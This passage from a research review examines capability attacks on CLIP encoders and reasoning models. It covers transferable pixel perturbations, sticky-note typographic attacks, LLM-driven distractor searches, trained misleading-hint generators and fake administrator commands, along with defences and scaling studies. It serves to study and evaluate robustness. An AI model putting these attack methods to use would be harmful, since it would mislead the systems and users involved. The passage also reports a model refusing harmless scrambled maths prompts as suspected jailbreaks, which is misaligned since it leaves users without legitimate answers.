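They built the pattern using ImageNet photographs and pools of 16, 32 or 64 publicly available CLIP encoders with different designs and training data. Like Su and Balogh's label-free attack, the search used no captions. They looked for a pattern δ that made f(x + δ) as different as possible from f(x), averaged over many photographs and several encoders.

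Computing gradients for all of them at every step would be slow, so the search uses a quarter of the pool at a time. It chooses them with a rule from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to work out which slot machine pays best while playing. Each encoder gets a score of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a running average of how similar the encoder's lists are with and without the pattern, so it is high for encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled. nᵢ is the number of times the search has chosen this encoder, and n is the total number of choices. Suppose that after 100 choices, encoder A has an R of 0.5 and has been chosen 40 times, while encoder B has an R of 0.3 and has been chosen 10 times. Their scores are 0.98 and 1.26, so the search chooses B next. The pattern already works better on B, but B scores higher because it has been chosen less often.

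Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders that were not in the pools. They also tested four larger models that can describe pictures and answer questions about them: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2. Each joins a language model to a CLIP-type image encoder. The success rate is the relative fall in the task score, so at 75% the model kept a quarter of its original score. The last two rows average the results for the four larger models on two datasets each.

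| Task | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, eight datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 42.3% | 63.7% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Finding the right picture for a caption | 34.5% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Writing captions | 18.7% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| Answering questions about pictures | 21.4% | 28.6% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

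Most of the gain comes from the first 16 encoders. Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 added two points on classification and nothing on question answering. The bandit rule matters less than the paper suggests. With a pool of 16, it gave a success rate of 69.2% on classification, compared with 66.9% for choosing encoders at random. Choosing a few encoders at a time mainly makes the search faster, cutting it from 8 days to 2.3 on one graphics processor.

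The results also vary widely around these averages. With the largest pool, the pattern cut BLIP2's caption score on one dataset by 64%, but cut MiniGPT-4's score on a set of questions from blind people by only 4%. In classification, it did the most damage on CIFAR-100 (97.8%) and much less on ImageNet (63.4%). CIFAR pictures are tiny and must be enlarged for CLIP, so they may have little fine detail to interfere with the pattern.

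A limit of 12/255 is under 5% of the brightness range and three times the usual 4/255. People may notice the pattern on plain backgrounds, but almost anyone would still recognise the photograph.

### Shared data or a shared objective?

Training on similar pictures is not enough by itself to explain why encoders would share a weakness, and neither is training to match pictures with captions.

The attack doesn't need an encoder trained on the target's data. OpenAI trained five of the nine target encoders on a collection it has not released, while the encoders in the pools were trained on other collections, such as LAION and DataComp. But all these collections come from the web, so they contain similar kinds of pictures and probably many of the same ones.

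The attack also transfers between models trained with different objectives. Huang and colleagues tested older patterns built on ordinary image classifiers, which are trained on class labels rather than captions. The best of these succeeded 50.8% of the time against the nine CLIP encoders, about the same as the best earlier pattern built on a CLIP-type encoder (51.6%). The comparison is rough because the first pattern was built on several classifiers and the second on a single encoder. The best pattern built on a single classifier succeeded 42.0% of the time. A shared objective might therefore help somewhat, but most of the transfer happens without it.

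This fits the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment that photographs contain predictive but fragile patterns. Any model that learns to recognise objects could pick these up, whether it learns from labels or captions.

An encoder's training data and design affect the attack. Patterns built on encoders trained on satellite images looked like satellite images. Patterns built on convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, but those built on transformers worked against convolutional encoders. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that attacks built on the image encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, two large vision-language models, rarely worked on other models. The paper suggests that further training on more data had given these encoders more specialised features, though it did not isolate the cause.

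To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train encoders with each combination of data, objective and design, and measure how well attacks transfer between them. The results on LLaVA and the other larger models aren't enough to do this, because those models contain CLIP-type encoders and could inherit the encoders' weaknesses.

### When a written word overrides the object

Handwritten words can also fool CLIP, without a computed pixel pattern. In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP classified each object as whatever was written on its label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, recounts this discovery and a later explanation, that certain components in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder copy information about written text into the summary that CLIP compares with captions. According to *QuISE* (2026),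 later researchers had vision-language models write misleading words to suit each picture, and others used text in pictures to replace the model's task with a different one.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. In one example, a clock is beside the word "taxi", and a person would still see a clock. The researchers then copied each of the 1,162 photographs and, in the copy, painted over the word in the colour of the note. For each image, the model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

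| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a later model of the same type | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
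| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Given a choice between the object and the word on the note, CLIP chose the word about twice as often, whereas guessing would have scored 50%. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. The test probably exaggerates how often a stray word would mislead CLIP in practice, because the written word is always one of only two possible answers.

Both LLaVA models in the table use the same image encoder as the CLIP model in the first row. The larger one still got 85% right, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the object, and a good language model can use it. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make these systems less vulnerable. But the trend is uneven, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did no better than the smaller one, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion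 version.

GPT-4o lost less than three points. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so a sticky note may affect current models even less.

This attack is the closest parallel to the ring in Go, because a person can describe it in a sentence and carry it out without a computer. People suspected that KataGo was vulnerable because rings were rare in its games, but CLIP's weakness probably arises because pictures of things with written labels are very common on the web. The label usually agrees with the caption, so CLIP's training rewards it for reading. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs of animals would gain much less from reading, so broad training probably created this weakness.

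The choice of web data makes a large difference too. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different collections. Accuracy with the misleading word visible was 88.7% after training on an unfiltered collection, and 71.2% after training on a version that kept only pictures that CLIP scored as matching their captions. Such a filter may favour pictures with the caption's words printed in them. The encoder trained on the filtered data might also just be better at reading, which could make it easier to mislead with written words.

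The limited version of the breadth hypothesis is that broad training removes the blind spots people can find and exploit by hand. The sticky notes count against even this version for CLIP, but GPT-4o's result suggests that later models have largely overcome this blind spot.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked pictures

Most defences against pixel attacks descend from two methods that fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked pictures. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, set them side by side. In TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, each training step first finds the change δ that does most damage to a labelled picture, then adjusts the encoder to match the damaged picture with the right caption:

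minimise, over encoders f: the largest value over permitted δ of −log p(right caption | x + δ)

This ties the encoder to the classes in the fine-tuning data, and it does worse on others. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, drops the labels. It trains the new encoder to give an attacked picture the same list of numbers that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

minimise, over encoders f: the largest value over permitted δ of ‖f_original(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

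FARE's training target is CLIP's own output, so it should preserve more of what CLIP learned from its broad data. Naghavian and Tavassolipour introduced CAW, which gives more weight to attacked pictures for which the model's prediction is uncertain. They compared the methods on 15 datasets after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with image changes limited to 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
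|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.8% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 44.2% | 27.2% |
| FARE | 60.4% | 20.3% |
| CAW | 53.8% | 33.5% |

Fine-tuning CLIP with TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by about 21 points and raises accuracy under attack by 27. FARE lowers clean accuracy by only 4 points but protects less. When attacks can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, little protection remains, even if the fine-tuning uses the same limit. Su and Balogh found that accuracy across 13 datasets was then 8.5% with TeCoA and 4.1% with FARE.

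Naghavian and Tavassolipour acknowledge that they did not try adaptive attacks. This omission matters less for fine-tuning than for other defences. Fine-tuning puts the whole defence in the model's weights, so an attacker who computes gradients from those weights is already attacking the defence directly.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE's idea to the text encoder. During fine-tuning, their attack tries a blank space at 50 random positions in a caption, keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there. When an attacker could change one character in each news story, CLIP sorted 44.5% of them into the right topic, and fine-tuning raised this to 63.3%. They tested the new encoder with a stronger search than the one used in training.

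At first, the robust text encoder lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 65.5%, from 74.7% with FARE alone. Some one-character changes turn a word into a different word, and the encoder was learning to ignore the difference. Barring changes that created new English words recovered most of the lost accuracy. The text encoder doesn't protect against attacks on images, so resisting both kinds of attack requires fine-tuning both encoders.

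### Correcting pictures at test time

Other defences try to repair each picture as it arrives, without retraining CLIP. TTC uses the attacker's own method, searching for a small pixel change that moves the picture's list of numbers as far as possible from where the attacker put it. COLA, from Zhu and colleagues, keeps only the part of the list that lies along directions found in the captions, then compares several crops of the picture with several descriptions of each class. BaP, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked pictures produce a strong signal, and corrects only those pictures. ATAC, Su and Balogh's defence described earlier, flips and rotates the picture.

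These methods reduce clean accuracy only slightly and can look extremely effective, but most of the protection disappears in the adaptive tests of TTC and ATAC.

| Defence | Test | Change in clean accuracy | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255 | −5.6 points | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255 | −2.9 points | 76.7% | 7.2% |
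| BaP | ImageNet, 1/255 | −3.6 points | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| COLA | ImageNet, 1/255 | +0.7 points | 50.0% | Not tested |

ATAC was suspiciously more accurate on pictures altered by ordinary attacks than on clean ones, scoring 80.9% against 60.2% over all 13 datasets. Su and Balogh argue that the attacker pushes the picture directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. They tested this with attacks that reveal less. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, ATAC's accuracy over six datasets fell from about 81% to 35%, even though this attacker knew nothing about the defence.

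BaP held up better, but its adaptive test was weaker. The attacker tried to cause an error in the edited model while keeping the warning signal low, but did not account for the correction step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried only three settings for balancing these two aims. The middle one did the most damage, so a setting between those they tried might do more. The 27.2% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit.

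Zhu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on COLA to future work. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds corrective noise to each picture, reports a gain of 52 points under attack and a loss of about one point on clean pictures, but it assumes the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. Even without adaptive attacks, existing test-time defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, according to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), and Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results agree. On general object pictures at 4/255, TTC kept 14.7% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 0.6% under AutoAttack, while BaP went from 57.2% to 35.3%.

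Test-time correction has so far done little to protect the larger models built on CLIP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and had LLaVA describe them. On a scale where LLaVA's descriptions of the clean photographs score 100, its descriptions of the attacked ones scored 21.1, and correction with BaP raised this only to 24.6.

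## Can irrelevant text make reasoning models get mathematics wrong?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Mathematics suits capability attacks on these models because a problem usually has one right answer, which software can check and an irrelevant remark can't change. An ordinary sentence may be enough for an attack, without odd strings of words or computed pixel changes. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a sentence about how much cats sleep to any mathematics problem more than doubles a model's chance of getting it wrong.

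The detailed results in the same paper don't support this claim. Anyone can type a sentence about cats, so the claim, if true, would count against even the limited version of the breadth hypothesis, which says that broad training removes the blind spots people can exploit by hand.

### How CatAttack finds its sentences

The method, called CatAttack, adapts a procedure for writing jailbreaks in which one language model attacks another and uses each failure to improve its next attempt. Rajeev and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker. They give it a problem, the right answer and its earlier failed attempts, and ask it to add words before or after the problem without changing the problem. GPT-4o then reviews its draft and corrects any change of meaning. A second model tries to solve the altered problem, and a third, the judge, checks its solution against the right answer. The cycle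 repeats until the second model gets the problem wrong or the attacker has made 20 attempts.

Rajeev and colleagues wanted to attack DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but it was too slow and expensive to query at every step of the search. They therefore searched for attacks on a cheaper proxy, DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and then tried the successful ones on R1.

The CatAttack test started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong before any attack. The attack made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618 (35%). R1 got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong (20%).

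Both figures probably overstate the attack's effect. With 20 tries per problem, an ordinary error rate of just over 2% per try would produce the 35%. V3 got 19% of the original problems wrong, and answering a problem correctly once doesn't show that it can do so reliably, so many of its 574 failures may have been ordinary mistakes. Rajeev and colleagues also don't report how many of the 574 problems R1 would have missed in their original form.

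Rajeev and colleagues checked the attacks that had worked on R1 by hand and found that only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. They solved those problems themselves, and R1's answer differed from theirs in about 80% of cases. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems. In the other 20%, R1's answer matched theirs, so the judge or the reference answer was presumably wrong.

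### Testing the headline figure

Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences from the successful attacks that could follow any problem. The first, about cats, is an irrelevant remark. The second, advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, contains a number that a model could use by mistake in a problem about money. The third, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", is a hint that is nearly always false.

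They added each sentence to 225 new problems and ran every version six times on R1 and on a smaller "distilled" model trained on R1's answers. The table gives the number of errors as a multiple of that on the original problems.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
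| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The abstract describes the combined result as an increase of more than 300%. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the added sentences and 4.5% with them, which is three times as high, an increase of 200%, or three more errors per hundred problems.

Even this comparison may be unfair. The 4.5% counts every problem on which any of the three sentences led to an error, so R1 had three chances to fail. Rajeev and colleagues calculated the 1.5% from ten runs on each original problem, but they don't say whether it allows for three tries. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in one run, and errors are independent, then three runs on the original problem would produce at least one error with a probability of

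1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

This is almost exactly the error rate under attack. For the distilled model, the same calculation turns a baseline of 2.8% into 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% that Rajeev and colleagues measured. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three clean tries would probably include at least one error less often than calculated here.

The results for single sentences don't have this problem. If the baseline is 1.5%, the advice about saving raised R1's error rate to about 2.6%, and the question about 175 raised it to 3.0%. The cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's errors by about a quarter, so the table does not support the claim that it more than doubles the chance of error. The numbers are also small, since an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four problems, and the most effective sentence added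 about three or four more. For comparison, the worst of Romanou and colleagues' simple changes to wording, which nobody had tuned, lowered GPT-5's score on multiple-choice tests by about 9 points.

Rajeev and colleagues later presented the attack at a 2025 conference on language models, according to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*

### Would a person ignore the added sentences?

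Almost anyone would ignore the cat sentence, but the advice about saving can look like part of the problem. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be 25,000/10 + 1,500, or $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625. That is the revenue Kim would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to recover the cost:

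0.8 × (4,625 − 1,500) = 2,500

The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem. A careful person would probably see that it isn't one, but a student who expects every number in an exercise to matter might make the same mistake.

The question suggesting that the answer is around 175 is relevant to the problem, since it concerns the answer. In one example, R1 had to find the side of a triangle, whose correct length is 61. After an error led to a contradiction, its reasoning referred to the suggested answer, and it gave 175. A person who was stuck might also take such a question as a hint from whoever set the problem.

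The paper's main example of this sentence appears to be wrong. In the problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. According to the paper, the attack changed the model's answer from 171.43 to 160. But 160 is correct, because Jim weighs 40, and 160 − 120 is 40, a quarter of 160. Either the reference answer was wrong or the two answers are in the wrong order. When the whole effect comes from a few problems, errors like this in the reference answers could change the result noticeably.

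### Attacks that make answers longer

CatAttack also seemed to make models write longer responses. The table shows the share of responses that were more than 1.5, 2 or 4 times as long as the same model's response to the original problem.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
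| Distilled R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

In the triangle example, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. But a reasoning model's response length varies from run to run even on the same problem, so some of the responses in the table would have been longer anyway. Rajeev and colleagues don't compare two runs on the same original problem. For o1 and o3-mini, they report only these lengths, not any rise in errors.

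OverThink, an attack that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, is designed only to make models generate more text. As Rajeev and colleagues describe it, the attacker hides a harmless but laborious task in a document that the model retrieves while answering a question. This made models such as R1 and o1 produce up to 46 times as many tokens. A person might also waste time on the decoy, but could see that it was irrelevant and skip it. OverThink wastes the operator's time and money, but it is a capability attack only if it also makes the final answer wrong.

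### Irrelevant remarks and unneeded numbers

Researchers were distracting language models with irrelevant text before CatAttack. In 2023 Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into grade-school word problems and found that models were easily distracted. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of such problems from templates. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites their finding that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

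Suppose a problem says that Ana picks 40 apples and then 30 more, five of them slightly bruised, and asks how many apples she has. The answer is 70, but a model that has learned to use every number it sees may subtract five. Textbook exercises rarely contain useless numbers, so this habit would work well on most of them. A careful person might hesitate over the bruised apples but would still count them, so problems like this are fair tests as long as the extra clause doesn't affect the answer.

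Golsefid tested how much irrelevant text it takes to make a model fail. The study turned 100 of the problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests by changing them in several ways, at up to five levels of severity. One kind of change adds sentences that are on topic but irrelevant, and another pads the whole problem to make it longer. Each altered problem had to keep the original numbers and answer, and a language model checked that the added text was not needed. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed on these two kinds of change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them without trouble.

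In other recent tests, irrelevant remarks also did only mild harm, at least in mathematics. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had Gemini 3 Flash write distracting sentences and added them to test questions for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Accuracy fell by about 3% on grade-school mathematics, 9% on a broad test of academic knowledge and 19% on elementary science. The last two tests are multiple choice, so a distracting sentence may do more damage there by making a wrong option look better.

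In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put the irrelevant text into the solution instead of the problem. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a grade-school problem and asked them to complete it, using 100 problems for each kind of change. In one test they scattered useless facts, such as a character's birth year or favourite number, through a correct solution. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on average, and the largest loss was 6 points, for Ministral 3B. But the test was very easy. In the example they print, the text still contains the complete solution, so a model only had to copy the answer.

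### Hints that a model learns to write

False hints have more effect on strong models, especially when the attacker has practised writing them. In Seirênes, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues train a single model to play two roles. As the adversary, it writes a hint that should sound natural and plausible but lead toward a wrong solution. As the solver, it attempts the problem both with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is the difference between the two success rates:

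reward = p(problem) − p(problem with hint)

If the solver succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. If it succeeds in one of eight attempts without the hint, the reward can't be more than 0.125. The adversary therefore gains little from problems the solver already gets wrong. The CatAttack search doesn't correct for this, and counts any wrong answer as a success.

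Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B in this way, then had it write one hint for each problem in seven sets of mathematics problems. They gave the problems to two much stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three times with the hints and three times without. With the hints, average accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini. Both models did worse on all seven sets, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's largest loss was on a set of Olympiad-style problems, where its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.3%.

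These losses may understate what an attacker could do, because the adversary wrote one hint per problem without seeing how GPT-5.1 or Gemini responded, and so could not adapt the hints to them. However, the experiment did not include harmless text of the same length for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the false content. GPT-5.1 also scored strangely low without hints, with 43.3% on one competition where Gemini scored 90.0%. It may have been running with little or no reasoning, in which case the result shows less about how reasoning models respond to hints.

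A careful person could easily be misled by these hints, although Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not test them on people. The hints usually begin with a correct or familiar step and then add a false one. A geometry hint, for instance, may start from a true fact about two equal areas and then assume that the whole figure is symmetrical. An expert who checked each line would find the mistake, but a student working on a hard competition problem might trust the hint. A model that follows one has failed to check an argument, as people also do, whereas nobody would misread a photograph because of a few invisible pixel changes. These errors are therefore weaker evidence than the attacks on CLIP that broadly trained models have a weakness people don't share.

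Another result of the training resembles the arms race with KataGo. When the solver trained on a fixed stock of hints that it had written in advance, the hints soon became less effective. They lowered its success rate by more than 5 points in 8.7% of training steps in the first half of training, but in only 3.9% in the second half. When the adversary kept learning too, that share rose slightly, from 18.4% to 20.4%. The solver's average accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, but the adversary kept finding new hints that misled it.

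An attacker can also state a false rule or give an order. In Golsefid's tests, contradictory instructions were one of the few changes that made all four models collapse, including o4-mini, a reasoning model. The instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. These failures are less clearly errors in mathematics, because a person who received a problem followed by an order to disregard part of it might reasonably obey, and the right answer then depends on who had the authority to give the order. The same weakness exists outside mathematics. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) made models misclassify emails and reviews by planting false criteria in the text.

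### Errors planted in a partial solution

In their other tests, Aravindan and Kejriwal put mistakes into the beginning of the solution. In one, they replaced the result of a calculation with a wrong number. In another, they left the correct calculation in place and added that the problem's author believed something false, such as that 3/4 of 4,000 is −8,528. In a third, they changed the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, while keeping the quantity the same. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

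| Model | Wrong calculation | Author's false belief | Changed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −7 | −33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −7 | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −17 | −7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | +2 | −20 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | 0 | −8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −1 | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Average of all 13 models | −18 | −3 | −9 |

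Wrong calculations caused most of the errors, and small models made almost all of them. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The planted solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 without comment and answered 27. In another problem, the planted solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the number a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large also recalculated it, but didn't identify which number was wrong.

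A careful person would catch 40 − 7 = 89 at once, but 42 + 14 = 54 is easy to miss, and someone asked to finish a colleague's work might not recheck every sum. The instruction to complete a partial solution also implies that the existing part is right. These tests therefore measure whether a model checks the work it is given more than whether it can do the arithmetic.

The test with changed units is less convincing. Many of the questions ask something like "How long will it take?" without naming a unit. As Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, an answer in seconds would then be correct even though its number differs from the reference answer. GPT-5.2's loss of 8 points may be partly due to correct answers being marked wrong.

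To measure the effect of model size, Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with the planted error by its accuracy without one. For wrong calculations, this ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. For useless facts, it rose by less than 0.01, since even small models mostly ignored them. These slopes are rough because the companies don't disclose the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the researchers guessed them. Several of the small models are also older, so better training may explain part of the difference between small and large models.

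Nobody tuned these errors against the models, so an attacker who could choose which step to corrupt and make the mistake hard to notice would probably hurt the large models' performance more than these results suggest.

### Scrambled problems and the newest models tested

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested more recent models, but mostly by scrambling the problem instead of adding remarks. They changed the text of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some changes reversed the order of the words or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. Others put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or alternated the problem's words with those of a second, unrelated problem. When a problem needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule.

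GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempted jailbreak. Refusals still leave the user without an answer, but they don't show that the model is bad at mathematics.

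A careful person would not be misled by these changes, but might well make mistakes while unscrambling the text. Most of the models' failures probably also came from misreading the text, so they are little evidence of whether irrelevant text disturbs the reasoning that follows. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words, which leave the text readable. The open models did worst when the scrambling broke words into separate characters, which is especially awkward for language models because they read text in tokens of several characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

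Golikov and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models to solve several unrelated problems in one response and scoring only the last. The text before the last problem was readable but irrelevant to it, and the model had written much of it. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone, while the leading closed models were less affected. In some of the open models, they also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While the models worked on the last problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. They attribute the errors to this, but they did not test whether reducing it would restore accuracy.

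GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies. A search found no similar tests on models released in late 2026. CatAttack's error rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini suggest that crude distractions now matter less, but those tests used fixed changes. An attack that adapted its hints to one of the newest models would be a much harder test.

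## Do more training data and larger models reduce the damage?

To learn whether narrower models do worse under an attack, researchers have to run the same attack on many models. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

### The same attacks on 36 vision models

They used six families of test pictures: photographs with random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds, photographs with blur, noise or weather effects, and drawings and other renditions. The average attack success rate, in percent, fell as training data grew:

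success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

For 1.2 million images, the logarithm is 6.08, which gives a success rate of about 36%. For 22 billion, it is 10.34, which gives about 23%. The success rate therefore fell 13 points with about 18,000 times as much data, and it fell by the same amount with a model ten times as large.

Individual models often landed far from this line. The last column shows what the formula gives for each model's amount of data.

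| Model | Parameters | Training images | Success rate | Rate from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 million | 142 million | 10.3% | 30% |
| Swin v2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 33% |
| CLIP, EVA02-L | 428 million | 2 billion | 18.5% | 26% |
| BEiT v2-B, ImageNet plus a larger labelled set | 86 million | 14 million | 20.1% | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-L, DFN data | 428 million | 2 billion | 24.0% | 26% |
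| CLIP ViT-L, larger MetaCLIP set | 428 million | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 26% |
| BEiT v2-B, ImageNet only | 86 million | 1.2 million | 25.4% | 36% |
| CLIP ViT-L, smaller MetaCLIP set | 428 million | 400 million | 27.1% | 28% |

DINOv2-G, which learns from images without labels or captions, was the most robust of all 36 models. Its training set was carefully selected but less than a hundredth the size of the largest ones. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of captions and images collected from the web. Model size may explain much of the shortfall instead, because the weakest CLIP models were the smallest and the four larger ones in the table did slightly better than predicted.

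These four CLIP models are the same size but were trained on different data. EVA02, trained on data from two web collections, did best, though it also has a modified design and had extra pretraining. The model trained on DFN, a heavily filtered collection, handled colour changes well but failed on 88% of pictures under the strongest circular mask, compared with 70% for EVA02. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. If so, cleaning the data also made it less varied, which left the model worse at recognising such objects.

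### Separating data from model size

Models with more training data also tend to be larger. Across the 36 models, the correlation between the two (on logarithmic scales) was 0.59, so the first formula gives data some of the credit for size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

With model size held constant, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by only half a point, and going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers it by 2 points instead of 13. The two formulas imply that models trained on ten times as much data were typically about 1.6 times as large, and that their larger size accounts for most of the apparent benefit of data.

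But the second formula probably understates the effect of data. It is based on models that differ in design, objective and data quality, and DINOv2's excellent results with relatively few images make data look less important. Closely matched pairs show a larger effect. The two MetaCLIP models have the same size and a similar recipe, and training on six times as much data lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, while the formula predicts 0.4. Adding the larger labelled set to BEiT v2's training lowered it by 5.3 points, while the formula predicts 0.5. However, about 2 of those 5.3 points came from a single artificial background, and the extra training hardly changed the results on colour shifts.

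None of these comparisons isolates the effect of breadth. The larger labelled set has about 12 times as many images as ImageNet and covers many more kinds of object, so either difference could explain the improvement. Among models with equal amounts of data, those trained on web collections did about 7 points worse than the others, although web data are probably the most varied. Other differences, such as the weak results of small CLIP models, also affect that comparison.

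Even the best models were less accurate than people. Under one geometric mask at full strength, people classified more than 93% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 87% for the best of five models. One of the two models closest to human accuracy was a ResNet50 with only 26 million parameters, which Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures with a similar mask. Training against a particular attack therefore helped this small model more than vast amounts of general data helped some larger ones, but the protection failed against masks in new colours.

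### Does the ranking hold against stronger attacks?

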